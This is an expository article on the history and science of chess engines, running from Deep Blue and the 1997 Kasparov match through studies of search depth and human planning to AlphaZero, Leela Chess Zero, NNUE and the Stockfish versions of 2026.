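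On an ordinary computer, each new feature slows the evaluation, so the program can't search as deeply. Deep Blue's chips computed the features in hardware, and Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on a single position. But once the chips were made, the team could only change the features' weights, not add new features.

Deep Blue also drew on human games. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine checked each one overnight. Outside the book, it used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or with success. In 1996, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book for all of game 2, but the database still guided it along established theory up to move 13. The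 endgame databases played no critical part in either match.

### New York, May 1997

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch on 3 May in 45 moves. Deep Blue's last move reportedly came from a bug that stopped the program from selecting a move, so it played a default one.

Game 2 changed the match. Deep Blue placed both rooks on the a-column behind a pawn that could capture on b5, a formation that the exception for rooks rewarded. Campbell and colleagues call that rule critically important in this game. At move 36 the machine could have sent its queen into Black's position and won two pawns, but Kasparov would then have pushed his e-pawn and gained a dangerous counterattack. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns and put its bishop on e4, in front of the e-pawn. Computers of the time had a reputation for taking any material they could, and Kasparov had not expected one to pass up two pawns to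 keep control of the position.

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, but the position was probably a draw. His friends told him the next morning that he could have moved his queen to e3 and then, whatever Deep Blue did, kept giving check until the position repeated. Deep Blue had made this possible a move earlier by putting its king on the wrong square. Kasparov gave up half a point because he trusted the machine's calculation too much. With the other five results unchanged, a draw in this game would have made the final score 3–3.

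The next three games ended in draws, although Kasparov had an advantage in all of them. In game 3 he opened by moving his d-pawn a single square, hoping that Deep Blue would play worse without its opening book. In game 4 he ran short of time and may have missed a win. In game 5 the machine defended an endgame that had looked lost, and analysts later found that Kasparov had missed a win at move 44.

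On 11 May, with the score level, Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, a solid defence, and on move 7 attacked a white knight with a pawn. The known reply is to give up the knight for a pawn, which leaves Black's king stuck in the centre. Kasparov expected that a computer would not give up a piece unless it had calculated a concrete gain. Deep Blue gave up the knight at once, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and little more than an hour. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters who prepared the openings, later recalled that the team had entered the sacrifice into Deep Blue's opening book that same morning, which would mean that the best-known move of the match did not come from search.

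Deep Blue won 3½–2½, the first time a reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. The win earned its builders a $100,000 prize that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had established in 1980.

### Kasparov's accusations

After game 2, Kasparov alleged that a human grandmaster had intervened during play. Deep Blue's bishop move to e4 seemed to him, and to many others, too subtle for a machine. IBM answered that people had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed. Kasparov asked for the computer's logs, which IBM refused to provide at the time but later published on the internet. He also complained that IBM could study hundreds of his games while he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones.

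No one has produced evidence of human intervention, and the game itself gives reasons to doubt it. A strong grandmaster supervising the moves would have had to approve both the bishop move and, seven moves later, the king move that allowed a draw. The builders also published figures showing that, in the position just before the bishop move, even a version of Deep Blue running on one processor searched some lines to an estimated 29 to 39 plies. The figures don't show which move that version preferred, but they make it plausible that a search could reach the consequences of Black's counterattack.

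Running the full Deep Blue machine again could not have settled the dispute conclusively. Small timing differences between processors could alter its search, so it might choose a different move when given the same position twice.

Kasparov said that he lost the match because he could not recover from game 2. He demanded a rematch, and IBM refused. In a December 2016 interview, after reviewing the games for a book, he said that he had come to respect the Deep Blue team more and to think less of both his own play and the machine's.

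### When engines became reliably stronger

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2815. By Elo's formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 against him implies a rating nearly 60 points higher, and Hsu put Deep Blue's performance at about 2875. He added that no one should take the figure too seriously, given the small sample. The 1997 machine never played anyone else. The match showed that a machine could beat the champion, but six games, including one in which Kasparov resigned a drawn position, are weak evidence that it would usually do so.

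Results from the next few years support this caution. In 1998 Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, played eight games against Rebel 10, a program for ordinary personal computers. He lost the six faster games by 4½–1½ and won the two at tournament speed by 1½–½. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 at an elite tournament in Dortmund, an average result in that field. Three later matches between programs and the world's two leading players were drawn.

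| Date | Human player | Engine | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Kramnik, who had taken the classical world title from Kasparov in 2000, had favourable terms in his first match against Deep Fritz, in Bahrain. The programmers froze the program in advance and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could stop for the night and analyse the position with the program. He won games 2 and 3 by building long-term advantages that lay beyond the engine's search. He lost game 5 through a blunder. In game 6 he sacrificed a piece for an attack that failed against accurate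 defence, and he resigned in a position that later analysis suggests the engine could not have won.

Kasparov's matches in 2003 were similar. Against Deep Junior he reached a decent position in the deciding game and offered a draw because, he said, he was afraid of blundering. Against X3D Fritz he lost one game through a mistake and considered himself the better player overall. He may well have been, but a player who has to avoid every serious mistake for several hours is at a disadvantage against an opponent that doesn't get tired.

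The balance shifted toward the engines between 2004 and 2006. In October 2004 three engines played a team of three grandmasters in Bilbao, including Veselin Topalov and Ruslan Ponomariov, and won 8½–3½. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and purpose-built chess hardware, played Michael Adams, who was seventh in the world. Adams drew one game and lost five. By Elo's formula, such a score corresponds to a rating gap of about 400 points, though some commentators faulted his preparation. The engines won a second team match in Bilbao that November, 8–4. Ponomariov beat Fritz in that match on 21 November, the last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions.

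Kramnik, still world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. He received the program about six weeks beforehand and could watch its display as long as it was following its opening book. In game 2, he overlooked a mate in one move from an even position. The next three games were draws. In the final game he needed a win, chose a sharper opening than usual and lost badly, so Deep Fritz won the match 4–2. The program ran on two Intel processors and evaluated about eight million positions per second, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average.

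These results are more convincing together than individually, since a single blunder decided one of Kramnik's two losses in Bonn, and the engines and opponents varied. In the three matches of 2002 and 2003, engines scored 9 points from 18 games. In the four events from October 2004 to December 2006, they scored 26 from 36, equivalent to a lead of about 165 rating points. An engine first beat a reigning champion in a tournament game in February 1996 and in a match in May 1997, but engines became reliably superior only in about 2005 or 2006. The Bonn match was the last major one between a human and an engine on even terms.

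Special hardware soon became unnecessary. In August 2009 the engine Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won nine games and drew one at a tournament in Buenos Aires. It achieved a performance rating of 2898 while searching fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

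## How far ahead people and machines see, and what extra depth is worth

Pocket Fritz 4 performed about as well as Deep Blue while searching some 6,000 times fewer positions per second, so the number of positions an engine searches is a poor guide to its strength. Many people think engines play well because, like grandmasters, they see many moves ahead. Psychologists began measuring how far chess players look in the 1930s, and programmers began measuring what an extra ply of search is worth around 1980.

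### What players say while they think

In *Thought and choice in chess* (1978), De Groot examined why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. Starting in 1938, he gave players a position, asked them to choose a move and recorded what they said as they thought. His participants included the world champion, Alexander Alekhine, and his predecessor, Max Euwe. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, players first took in the position, then tried out some lines, examined a likely move in depth, and finally checked their reasoning.

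The grandmasters chose better moves, but they did not reliably look further ahead than the amateurs. Gobet (1998) recounts in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* that even the grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations. De Groot concluded that the important difference was what a master notices within the first few seconds.

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon turned this into a theory of expertise. They proposed that strong players remember thousands of chunks, small groups of pieces that often occur together. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, a chunk has three or four pieces and is linked in memory to typical moves, so recognizing it suggests what to play. Experts also reproduce positions from memory better than novices. *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*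 adds that experts recalled more chunks than short-term memory should hold, which led to a revised theory with larger stored structures called templates. The theory also fits the finding that masters lose little strength in speed chess, where they have hardly any time to calculate.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this account underrated calculation. He argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in depth. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* points out that de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are themselves some 600 rating points above the average player. Holding could cite a 1981 study by Neil Charness, in which average depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. But Charness's strongest players were well below grandmaster level, and he suggested that depth might stop growing near the top.

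Gobet repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players in four groups of twelve. Each player had up to 30 minutes to find White's best move in the position de Groot had used most.

| Group | Average rating | Positions examined | Average depth, in plies | First moves considered | Minutes before calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 2101 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
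| Class A | 1903 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B | 1699 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Average depth rose by about 0.6 ply per 200 rating points, which is close to Charness's figure and supports Holding. But the masters examined no more positions than the class A players and considered half as many first moves, as the recognition theory predicts. Average depth accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move.

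So a master's average line was two and a half full moves long. Each master's deepest line was 9.1 plies on average, and the longest of these was 14 plies. The longest line in the experiment was 23 plies, by a class A player.

Other studies disagree about how much the strongest players search. Pertti Saariluoma gave players tactical positions and ten minutes each, and found that masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while his international master and grandmaster examined only 23 and searched less deeply. Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004), used very complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster. Some of their counts were ten times those of earlier studies. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The stronger players searched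 faster, but the results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Campitelli and Gobet reconciled some of these results by proposing that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate more when the position requires it. This makes it hard to say in general how much of a grandmaster's strength comes from calculation, since the answer depends on the positions the experimenter chooses. Think-aloud studies also record only what players put into words.

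### Planning depth in a simpler game

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues inferred how far ahead people planned from the moves they played rather than from spoken reports. Two players took turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row won. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorize, but its features are simple enough to model.

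Their model resembles a small chess engine. It scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, extends the line that looks best so far and drops branches that score badly. It makes mistakes because its scores include random noise and it sometimes leaves out a pattern, as an inattentive person might. The researchers fitted the model to each player's choices and took the length of its preferred line as that player's planning depth. In games between 40 people, it predicted 41% of the moves not used in the fitting.

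Thirty people then played the game over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a ply per session. The researchers estimated that deeper planning added 36 points and fewer lapses of attention added 46, while slightly worse evaluation subtracted about 7. Depth also grew with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. These users improved their evaluation too, but had started with worse evaluation than the laboratory players.

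Another experiment limited 30 players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of the extra depth.

The fitted depths were mostly between four and six plies, more than the players reported and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that these depths do not mean that players plan every move equally definitely. The noise in the model adds up along a line of moves, so the later moves are only loosely planned. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower depths. The increase in depth with experience holds in both versions, so it is better established than the exact depths.

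People who have just learned a game probably look less far ahead than experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models beginners with quick, shallow simulation and experts with a search about five plies deep.

Recognition may make deeper planning possible. In a memory test, van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were better at reconstructing the patterns the model uses to score positions. A player who recognizes these patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. The researchers expect knowledge of less obvious features to matter more in chess, but they did not test this. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) still describe recognition versus look-ahead as an important debate.

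### What another ply is worth to an engine

An experimenter can change an engine's search depth and leave everything else alone, as Ken Thompson did with Belle. In his first experiment, versions that differed by one ply played twenty-game matches, at depths from three to eight. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) puts the average gain at 246 rating points per ply. A second experiment, with 300 games at depths from four to nine, gave an average of 217.

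These results surprised programmers, because nearly everyone had expected each further ply to add less than the one before. Other engines also gained steadily, at about 195 to 230 points per ply. In 1994 Peter Mysliwietz doubled the search speed of his program Zugzwang nine times and found an average gain of 109 points per doubling, with no sign of decline. The Szabos' program TechMate gained 156 points per doubling of its thinking time, but seemed to gain slightly less at longer times.

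Most of these matches were too short to reveal a decline. If one version scores 15 out of 20, the usual 95% margin of error puts its lead anywhere from about 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, so he had the commercial engine Fritz 6 play itself 14,650 times, always with one side searching a ply deeper. The table gives the deeper-searching side's results. The last column, calculated from his figures, leaves out the draws.

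| Depths | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gain | Share of decisive games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 80% |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 79% |
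| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 75% |

The gain per ply halved between the second row and the last. Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less at depths 9 to 12 than at depths 6 to 8, but he couldn't determine exactly how fast its value fell.

In a 2013 experiment with the engine Houdini 3, doubling the number of positions searched per move added less playing strength as the search grew. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions added 303 rating points, going from 32,000 to 64,000 added 179, and going from about two million to four million added 79. Gains may also be smaller when a program has very little computing power. Althoefer (2010) found this in programs that choose moves by playing random games.

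The value of a ply also depends on how much computing it takes. Each extra ply required about six times the computing on Belle, but the factor for a modern Stockfish at high depths is about 1.5. A machine ten times faster would have given Belle about 1.3 more plies, while it gives Stockfish nearly six. One more ply on Stockfish's display takes a much smaller increase in computing than one on Belle's, so it should add fewer points even if the same increase in computing were worth as much on both machines.

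### Why draws make the gains look smaller

Frequent draws keep a score close to 50%, even when only one side ever wins. If an engine wins ten games out of a hundred and draws the rest, it scores 55%, which Elo's formula converts into a lead of only 35 points. *truth from zero* (2017) reports a 2017 match in which DeepMind's AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, which amounts to a lead of 100 points.

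This compression matters more as engines improve. If chess is a draw with best play, as Shannon guessed, an engine can lose only by making a mistake that turns a drawn position into a lost one, however deep its opponent searches. As both sides make fewer of these mistakes, they draw more games and the measured value of extra depth shrinks towards zero, even if the deeper engine still evaluates more positions correctly.

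Draws seem to explain only part of the decline in Heinz's figures. Between depths 7 and 12, the deeper version's rating gain fell by half. With draws excluded, Elo's formula gives a fall of roughly a third, from about 300 points to 190.

Other experiments counted how often searching one ply deeper changes an engine's choice of move. In 347 test positions, the program Crafty changed its choice about 15% to 17% of the time at each new depth from 9 to 14 plies. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still did so about 15% of the time at 16 plies. This roughly steady rate doesn't show that later changes improved play as much as earlier ones, because a program may switch between two moves that both lead to a draw.

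Draws have also become more common among people. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) links this to Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, tournament players drew a larger share of their games than in any month in the data before the pandemic. Better preparation with engines may be the reason, but the pandemic interrupted tournament play at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

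### Faster computers and better programs

Estimates of how much engines owe to hardware vary widely. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the programs' computing power grew by a factor of about 10^8. (Neil Thompson is not the Thompson who built Belle.) A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

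That 88% almost certainly overstates the effect of hardware. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so comparing ratings with computing power attributes to hardware much of the improvement that came from better programming. The ratings also come from two different pools, with games against people used up to 2006 and games between engines after that.

In a 2013 study summarized by *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software. For chess, she took published estimates of how much a doubling of hardware adds and credited software with the rest of the improvement. Across several fields, she judged the gains from algorithms to be 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Her estimate for chess depends on how much a doubling is assumed to add, and doublings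 add less as engines get stronger.

A more direct method is to run a new program with an old computer's resources. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) did this for Stockfish 8 by limiting the number of positions it could search. It estimated that a 100 MHz 486 PC, a type of computer sold from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win, would have been enough for the engine to match Kasparov's rating of about 2850. By this estimate, better programs were worth as much as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress.

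The experiment simulated the 486's slower processor instead of running the games on a real one, and it kept the memory constant. It also compared engine ratings with Kasparov's human rating, although the two come from different pools. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* gave a similar figure, also an estimate rather than a match result, of 2900 to 2950 for Stockfish 11 on a 75 MHz Pentium.

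*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tests how much extra computing an old chess program needs to match a new one. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games to a current Stockfish, so that match could not measure the gap. In a second comparison, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, desktop processors of similar price became about eight times faster.

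Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing closed 189 points of the gap, which was 379 points on CCRL, a list that includes many engines, and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests of one version against another. Faster hardware therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the progress and better software for the rest. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because the 189 points also came from games between versions of Stockfish, and such games exaggerate rating differences. Counting in doublings gives a similar result, with three from hardware and five from software, so the hardware's share is 3/8. All the games allowed 30 seconds or less per side, so the split may differ at tournament speed.

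These swap tests are better evidence than the long historical correlation because they change the program and the computer separately. But much of the software progress is better pruning and move ordering, which let an engine search deeper on the same computer, so the share due to software does not measure how much better engines judge positions.

### Why engines win

When engines overtook the champions, their main advantage was that they missed less. In three minutes, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions and followed every line to an average of 12.2 plies. The masters in Gobet's study followed their deepest lines to about nine plies but examined only 58 positions. Deep Blue looked only a few plies further than they did, except in forcing lines, which it followed much further.

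The games of the period fit this explanation. Kramnik's wins in Bahrain suggest that he saw further than Deep Fritz on some strategic questions, but in Bonn he overlooked a mate in one. Similarly, the players in van Opheusden's timed games looked further ahead but also overlooked more, and they gained nothing from the extra depth.

Seeing further ahead has mattered more since then. The experiments with Belle and Fritz show that extra depth wins games even when both sides evaluate positions in the same way. But they can't fully separate the benefit of seeing further from that of missing less, because in an engine that prunes, another round of search also re-examines moves that earlier rounds searched too shallowly.

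Better judgement also adds strength. Stockfish 12 was the first official version to use a neural network for evaluation. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* puts it about 130 rating points above Stockfish 11, though a contributor to *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* put the difference at about 50. Thompson and colleagues found that doubling a computer's speed adds 73 points, so a gain of 130 is worth as much as making the computer more than three times faster. AlphaZero relied even more heavily on judgement and beat Stockfish while searching far fewer positions.

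## Engines that learned to judge positions

The Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero in 2017 still judged positions by adding up features that programmers had chosen and weighted, as Deep Blue had. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, gave AlphaZero no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and it learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same method, with almost the same settings, also produced programs that beat the leading programs for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

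### One network, two outputs

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, as a policy network does. The second, v, estimates the result of the game, as a value network does, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. In an older engine, v corresponds to the evaluation and p to the rules for deciding which moves to try first.

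The network began with random weights, so the first games were close to random play. Before each move, the program ran a tree search guided by the network and then picked a move in line with how often the search had visited it. Once the game was over, every position in it provided two corrections. The final result, z, showed what v should have been, and the search's visits showed what p should have been. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move to which the network had given a probability of 20%, training pushed the 20% up towards 70%. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

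(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where π is a move's share of the visits and the sum runs over the legal moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) Suppose the network rates a position +0.3 and the player to move goes on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69. A rating of −0.8 would have made it only 0.04.

This works because a move chosen after a search is usually better than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict the search's choice immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses. The results of finished games provide an independent check on the network's estimates, since the rules of chess determine each result.

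AlphaZero trained for about nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four, in test games played at one second per move. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the training games, which would have taken a single chip about five years. Another 16 chips, of a newer type, trained the network.

### Choosing which moves to examine

AlphaZero uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the way there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

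Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated the position. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move there. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.

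Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 1.5. Move A is a safe developing move, and move B gives up a pawn.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 89 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10/90 = 0.083 | 0.383 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.5 × 0.20 × 10/10 = 0.300 | 0.400 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. If B leads to another position worth 0.10, its total falls to 0.374 and the search goes back to A. If the new position is worth 0.90, B's average rises to 0.18 and its total to 0.454, so the search continues with B. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

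Silver and colleagues compare this selective search to Shannon's type B design. Unlike Shannon's test for plausible moves, AlphaZero's rule never permanently discards a move, because the bonus for a rarely searched move keeps growing as visits to the position add up. If the exploration constant c is 1.5 and an untried move is scored as a draw (0), even a move with a probability of one in a thousand would be chosen over a move averaging 0.30 after about 40,000 visits. AlphaZero searched some 60,000 positions per second, so this would take less than a second at the top of the tree. Deeper in the tree, where positions get fewer visits, the program can still miss such a move.

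AlphaZero's Q averages many evaluations, so a single error has less effect than in minimax, where one mistaken score can decide the move. Because most visits go to the best replies, Q still ends up close to a minimax value.

### The match and its critics

DeepMind first announced AlphaZero in a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which reported the 100-game match against Stockfish. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, pointed out that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, since a program normally saves time on easy moves for the hard ones. He also said the transposition table was far too small for so many processor threads and the version of Stockfish was a year old. Others complained that Stockfish had no opening book.

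The *Science* paper reported a new and longer match.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
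| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero scored 574½ out of 1,000, a lead of 52 rating points, which is about half the lead implied by the 2017 result. The critics were therefore probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but it still won under conditions close to those of an engine championship. DeepMind also tested the remaining objections one at a time, and AlphaZero won further matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish, against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from opening positions that people or championship organizers had chosen.

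The hardware is harder to compare. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips, each roughly as fast for this purpose as a high-end graphics card of the time, and Stockfish can't use such chips. Silver and colleagues gave each program the hardware it was designed for, so the match compares two complete systems and doesn't show which method makes better use of a given amount of computing. One of their experiments reduces that uncertainty, because AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of its opponent's thinking time and so examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's.

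### Two pawns behind for twenty moves

Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaZero gave up material in several games for a long-term advantage. In one example from the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero, playing White, pushed a pawn on move 7 to a square where Black could take it. It was a pawn behind after move 9 and two behind after move 15. This is the position after Black's 27th move, with capital letters for White's pieces.

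```
8  r  .  .  r  .  q  k  .
7  p  n  .  p  .  .  p  .
6  .  p  p  .  .  p  B  p
5  .  .  n  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  P  B  .  .  Q  P
3  .  .  .  .  R  .  P  .
2  P  .  .  .  .  P  .  .
1  R  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

On Shannon's scale, Black leads by 32 points to 30. But White's bishop is on g6, next to Black's king, and no pawn can ever force it away because the only two that could have attacked that square have already moved past it. Black's queen has retreated to the back row, and both knights are on the other side of the board.

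Neither side captured anything between moves 21 and 35. White brought its rooks to the e-column and moved one deep into Black's position on move 35. In the exchanges that followed, White won both pawns back, the second of which had never moved from d7. With the queens gone and material level, White's rooks were much more active than Black's. White won a pawn on move 51 and another on move 66, and Black resigned after move 70.

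White was two pawns behind at move 15 and level again at move 38, about 45 plies later. Most of the moves in between were quiet, and Black had several reasonable replies to them, so no forced sequence led from the sacrifice to its reward. An engine that counted only material would have had to search through all those moves to find any return for the pawns. AlphaZero could make the sacrifice without searching that far if its network had learned that positions with such active pieces and such a confined opposing king tend to end well. Shannon included long-term factors in the evaluation for the same reason, but he had to specify each one and guess its weight.

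The moves don't show what AlphaZero calculated, and its search may have covered more of the continuation than a person would guess. The game also comes from the match whose conditions were disputed, and DeepMind published it in a selection of AlphaZero's wins.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so other people had to rebuild it to test the method. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish programmer, started Leela Chess Zero in early 2018 from the code of Leela Zero, a public Go program that Gian-Carlo Pascutto had written from DeepMind's papers. The project used volunteers' graphics cards instead of thousands of Google's chips. Each volunteer ran a program that downloaded the current network, played games against itself and sent them to a central server. The server trained the network on these games and sent out the improved version. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut,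 Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes Leela as an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero.

Leela reached the top within a year. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game final between the two best engines. Stockfish won the final that ended in February 2019, one of its victories listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, beating Leela by ten wins to nine with 81 draws. Leela won the TCEC title in Seasons 15 and 17, and a championship run by the website Chess.com. Stockfish regained the Chess.com title by 82½ points to 81, although Leela won their head-to-head games by four wins to three, according to *Stockfish Strikes Back, Tops Lc0 In Computer Chess Championship*.

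These results are better evidence for the method than DeepMind's own matches, because Leela is public and the organizers had no stake in it. Leela has also become useful outside championships. Researchers have looked for signs of look-ahead inside its network, and strong players play against it in games where it starts with a piece missing.

### A small network for a fast search

AlphaZero's kind of network is too slow for an alpha-beta engine, which gets its strength from evaluating millions of positions per second. In 2018, the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu introduced a network fast enough for such engines in shogi, the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted it to Stockfish.

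NNUE saves time because a single move changes very little on the board. The inputs are simple facts such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f6". The first version for Stockfish had 40,960 of these facts for each side, one for every combination of 64 king squares, 64 squares for another piece and ten kinds of piece. At most 30 can be true at once. The first layer holds a list of 256 numbers for each fact and adds up the lists for those that are true. When a knight moves, one fact stops being true and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one list and adds another instead of summing all 30 again. Only a move by a side's own king makes the program redo that side's whole sum. The later layers are tiny, and the whole network runs on an ordinary processor.

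The training also differed from AlphaZero's. The first Stockfish networks learned from positions that Stockfish had already scored with a search of moderate depth, so they learned to estimate the score such a search would give. Stockfish could then use that estimate at the end of every line it searched.

Programmers often compare engines using game pairs, in which the engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reports the developers' estimate that Stockfish 12, which introduced NNUE in 2020, would win at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost.

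Stockfish was already narrowly ahead of Leela before it adopted a neural network. It won the TCEC Season 18 final, which ended in July 2020, by 23 wins to 16. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* records that Stockfish first used its network, NNUE, in the following season. By the developers' own figures, even Stockfish 11, with its handcrafted evaluation, was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. That is more than AlphaZero's 52-point lead in 2018, although games between versions of one engine exaggerate such gains. NNUE made Stockfish's narrow lead last, and it has won every TCEC season since, for twelve titles in a row including Season 18.

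### How strong engines are in 2026

The newest version is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. The developers measured a gain of up to 44 rating points over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17. They trained the latest network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela, Stockfish's old rival. Part of Stockfish's judgement therefore comes from imitating Leela's slower network, which it doesn't need to run during play.

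In the TCEC final of Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless, a relative newcomer, by 59 points to 41. Leela had lost the previous season's final with 42½ points. Stockfish's 59% corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points, but the opening positions affect that figure. The organizers choose unbalanced openings to avoid long runs of draws, and each engine plays both sides of them. Stockfish lost 23 of the 100 games in Season 29, and only 36 were draws, compared with 81 in the final of early 2019.

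Stockfish is at or near the top of the rating lists, though not by much. On the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed in May, Stockfish 17.1 was first with a rating of 3792. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives newer figures for two chess variants with shuffled starting positions.

| List | Stockfish 18 | Reckless 0.9.0 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer Random | 4093 | 4101 | 8 to 9 |
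| Chess324 | 3829 | 3822 | 5 |

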